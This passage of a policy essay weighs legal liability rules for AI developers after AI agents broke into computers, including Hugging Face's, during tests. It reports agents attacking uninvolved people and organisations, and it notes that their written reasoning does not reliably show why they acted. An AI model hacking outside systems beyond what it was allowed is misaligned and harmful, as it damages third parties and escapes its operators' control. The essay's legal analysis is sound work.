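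Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. The second objection is more serious. An employer can dismiss or report a dishonest employee, and a jury can understand why the employee's intention matters. Here, a developer with excellent safeguards could become a criminal because a court inferred a state of mind from software. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an essay on an online forum, would go further and have courts ask directly whether the AI had the intent that a crime requires. The agents' written reasoning would be the obvious evidence, but it does not reliably show why they acted.

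### The Hawley and Murphy bill

In early October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under the bill, as summarized in Chinese by 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

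Before the bill was introduced, Hawley described it differently, saying it would cover "reckless design" by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The difference matters because "should have known" is a negligence standard. If the bill applies it to developers, a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was aware of the danger. OpenAI plainly knew that its agents could hack, so the trial would depend on its safeguards. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which is a severe penalty for negligence.

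The bill's civil provisions might help Hugging Face more than strict liability would. The CFAA already lets victims recover the cost of responding to an attack. If they could sue a careless developer under it, they would avoid the economic loss rule and would not have to prove intentional access. Congress would also have to change the CFAA section that bars claims for negligent software design.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that amending the CFAA might not help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could address that concern by making the law apply to anyone who carelessly runs a program capable of breaking into computers, whether or not it uses AI, but it would then also apply to many ordinary security researchers.

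Other federal proposals focus on civil claims. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim on grounds including defective design and failure to warn (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*). Part of that claim would still require proof of a failure to take reasonable care. Any of these bills that does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

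### The case against

The economic argument for strict liability assumes that developers receive most of the benefit of what they do, which is not true of safety tests. Suppose the test that is worth $300,000 to the developer also saves the public $1 million, because software owners learn which weaknesses to fix. Its total benefit of $1.3 million exceeds the expected loss of $500,000, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it, because the developer would pay for the whole loss and gain only $300,000.

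The same problem affects outside testers. The Economist reports that an assessment of OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest systems by the UK's AI Security Institute led to 19 attacks on uninvolved people and organisations. The institute always allows internet access in such tests. If the tester were strictly liable, a public body would have to pay damages for tests that showed the models were dangerous. If the developer were strictly liable, it might stop giving the institute access to its models. Legislators could exempt safety tests, but a general exemption would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

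Opponents also worry that strict liability could hold back useful products. Slabe points out that activities subject to strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, usually have a narrow purpose, whereas AI has an enormous range of good uses. At the September hearing on Hawley's plans, Republican senators said that America must not fall behind China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had already argued that Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. These objections apply more to released products than to internal tests.

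Liability without proof of fault will sometimes fall on careful companies. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people would rather ask whether a developer was negligent or had suffered "an unavoidable accident" (eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). In a civil case, the response to this objection is that somebody has to bear the loss and the victim was usually careful too. That response does not work in a criminal case, because a conviction is supposed to condemn the defendant. Slabe opposes strict criminal liability for this reason, though he is sympathetic to Weil's civil version.

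Strict liability also doesn't deter a company from risking more than it can pay. A developer worth $50 billion loses no more from a $500 billion catastrophe than from a $50 billion one. To address this, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) calls for courts to award punitive damages more freely, and elsewhere Weil proposes basing them on the uninsurable disaster that a developer risked. If a test that did $1 million of damage also had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the punitive award would be $100 million. But nobody can estimate that chance with confidence, and an award of 100 times the compensation would probably be unconstitutional after *State Farm*.

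The law could also require developers to carry insurance, but insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks or charge more than small developers can afford. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and in return caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion per accident. A similar scheme for AI would make compensation more certain in all but the worst disasters, where victims would have to rely on Congress to cover any damages above the cap.

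Some opponents mainly object to leaving the matter to the states. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) recounts the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil answered that a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation threatened to leave a vacuum. The Senate rejected that ban 99 to 1 in July 2025, but in June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would override some state AI laws in exchange for protections against deepfakes and harm to children (Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*). A law that overrode only state AI statutes could block the New York and Rhode Island bills but leave ordinary negligence claims intact. If it also overrode state tort law, victims would need a new federal claim.

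Other bills would limit developers' liability directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect a developer from some claims when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses its product to serve a client, provided the developer publishes certain information about the model. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers that publish safety reports from liability for catastrophic harm, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. Such a bill would make a developer's knowledge far more important, because a company that was only careless would still be liable for smaller harms but not for catastrophic ones.

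### The July attack under each rule

The table assumes that each rule had been in force in July 2026. None would apply retrospectively to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Rule | What the claimant or prosecutor would still have to prove | Result for the July attack | Does the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity qualifies, and it caused physical harm | Hugging Face's costs are mostly financial | Probably not |
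| Weil's rule, or a state statute like the 2025 Rhode Island bill | The agents caused a loss that the law covers | Hugging Face recovers without proving carelessness | Yes, if the law covers financial loss |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect caused covered damage to an individual | Hugging Face is a company | No |
| Slabe's offence | The system caused harm above the threshold, and OpenAI had developed and deployed it | OpenAI must prove that its precautions were reasonable | Yes, if the harm is above the threshold |
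| Diamantis's proposal | OpenAI controlled and benefited from the agents, and their conduct shows a guilty state of mind | The agents' break-in could count as OpenAI's crime | Yes, if a court accepts benefit and intent |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | OpenAI should have known its agents could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | A prosecution becomes realistic, and Hugging Face may be able to recover its response costs | Probably |
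| RISE Act | The same as now, since no professional was using the model for a client | The protection does not apply | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The same as now, since the harm was not catastrophic | The protection does not apply | No |

Some of these rules would treat Anthropic's intrusions differently from the other company's. Weil's rule would not, because it ignores how each attack happened. Anthropic might find it harder than the other company to defend itself under Slabe's offence, since it could have found the open internet connection with a simple check. It would probably have an easier defence under Diamantis's proposal, because its agents mostly thought they were attacking fictional targets.
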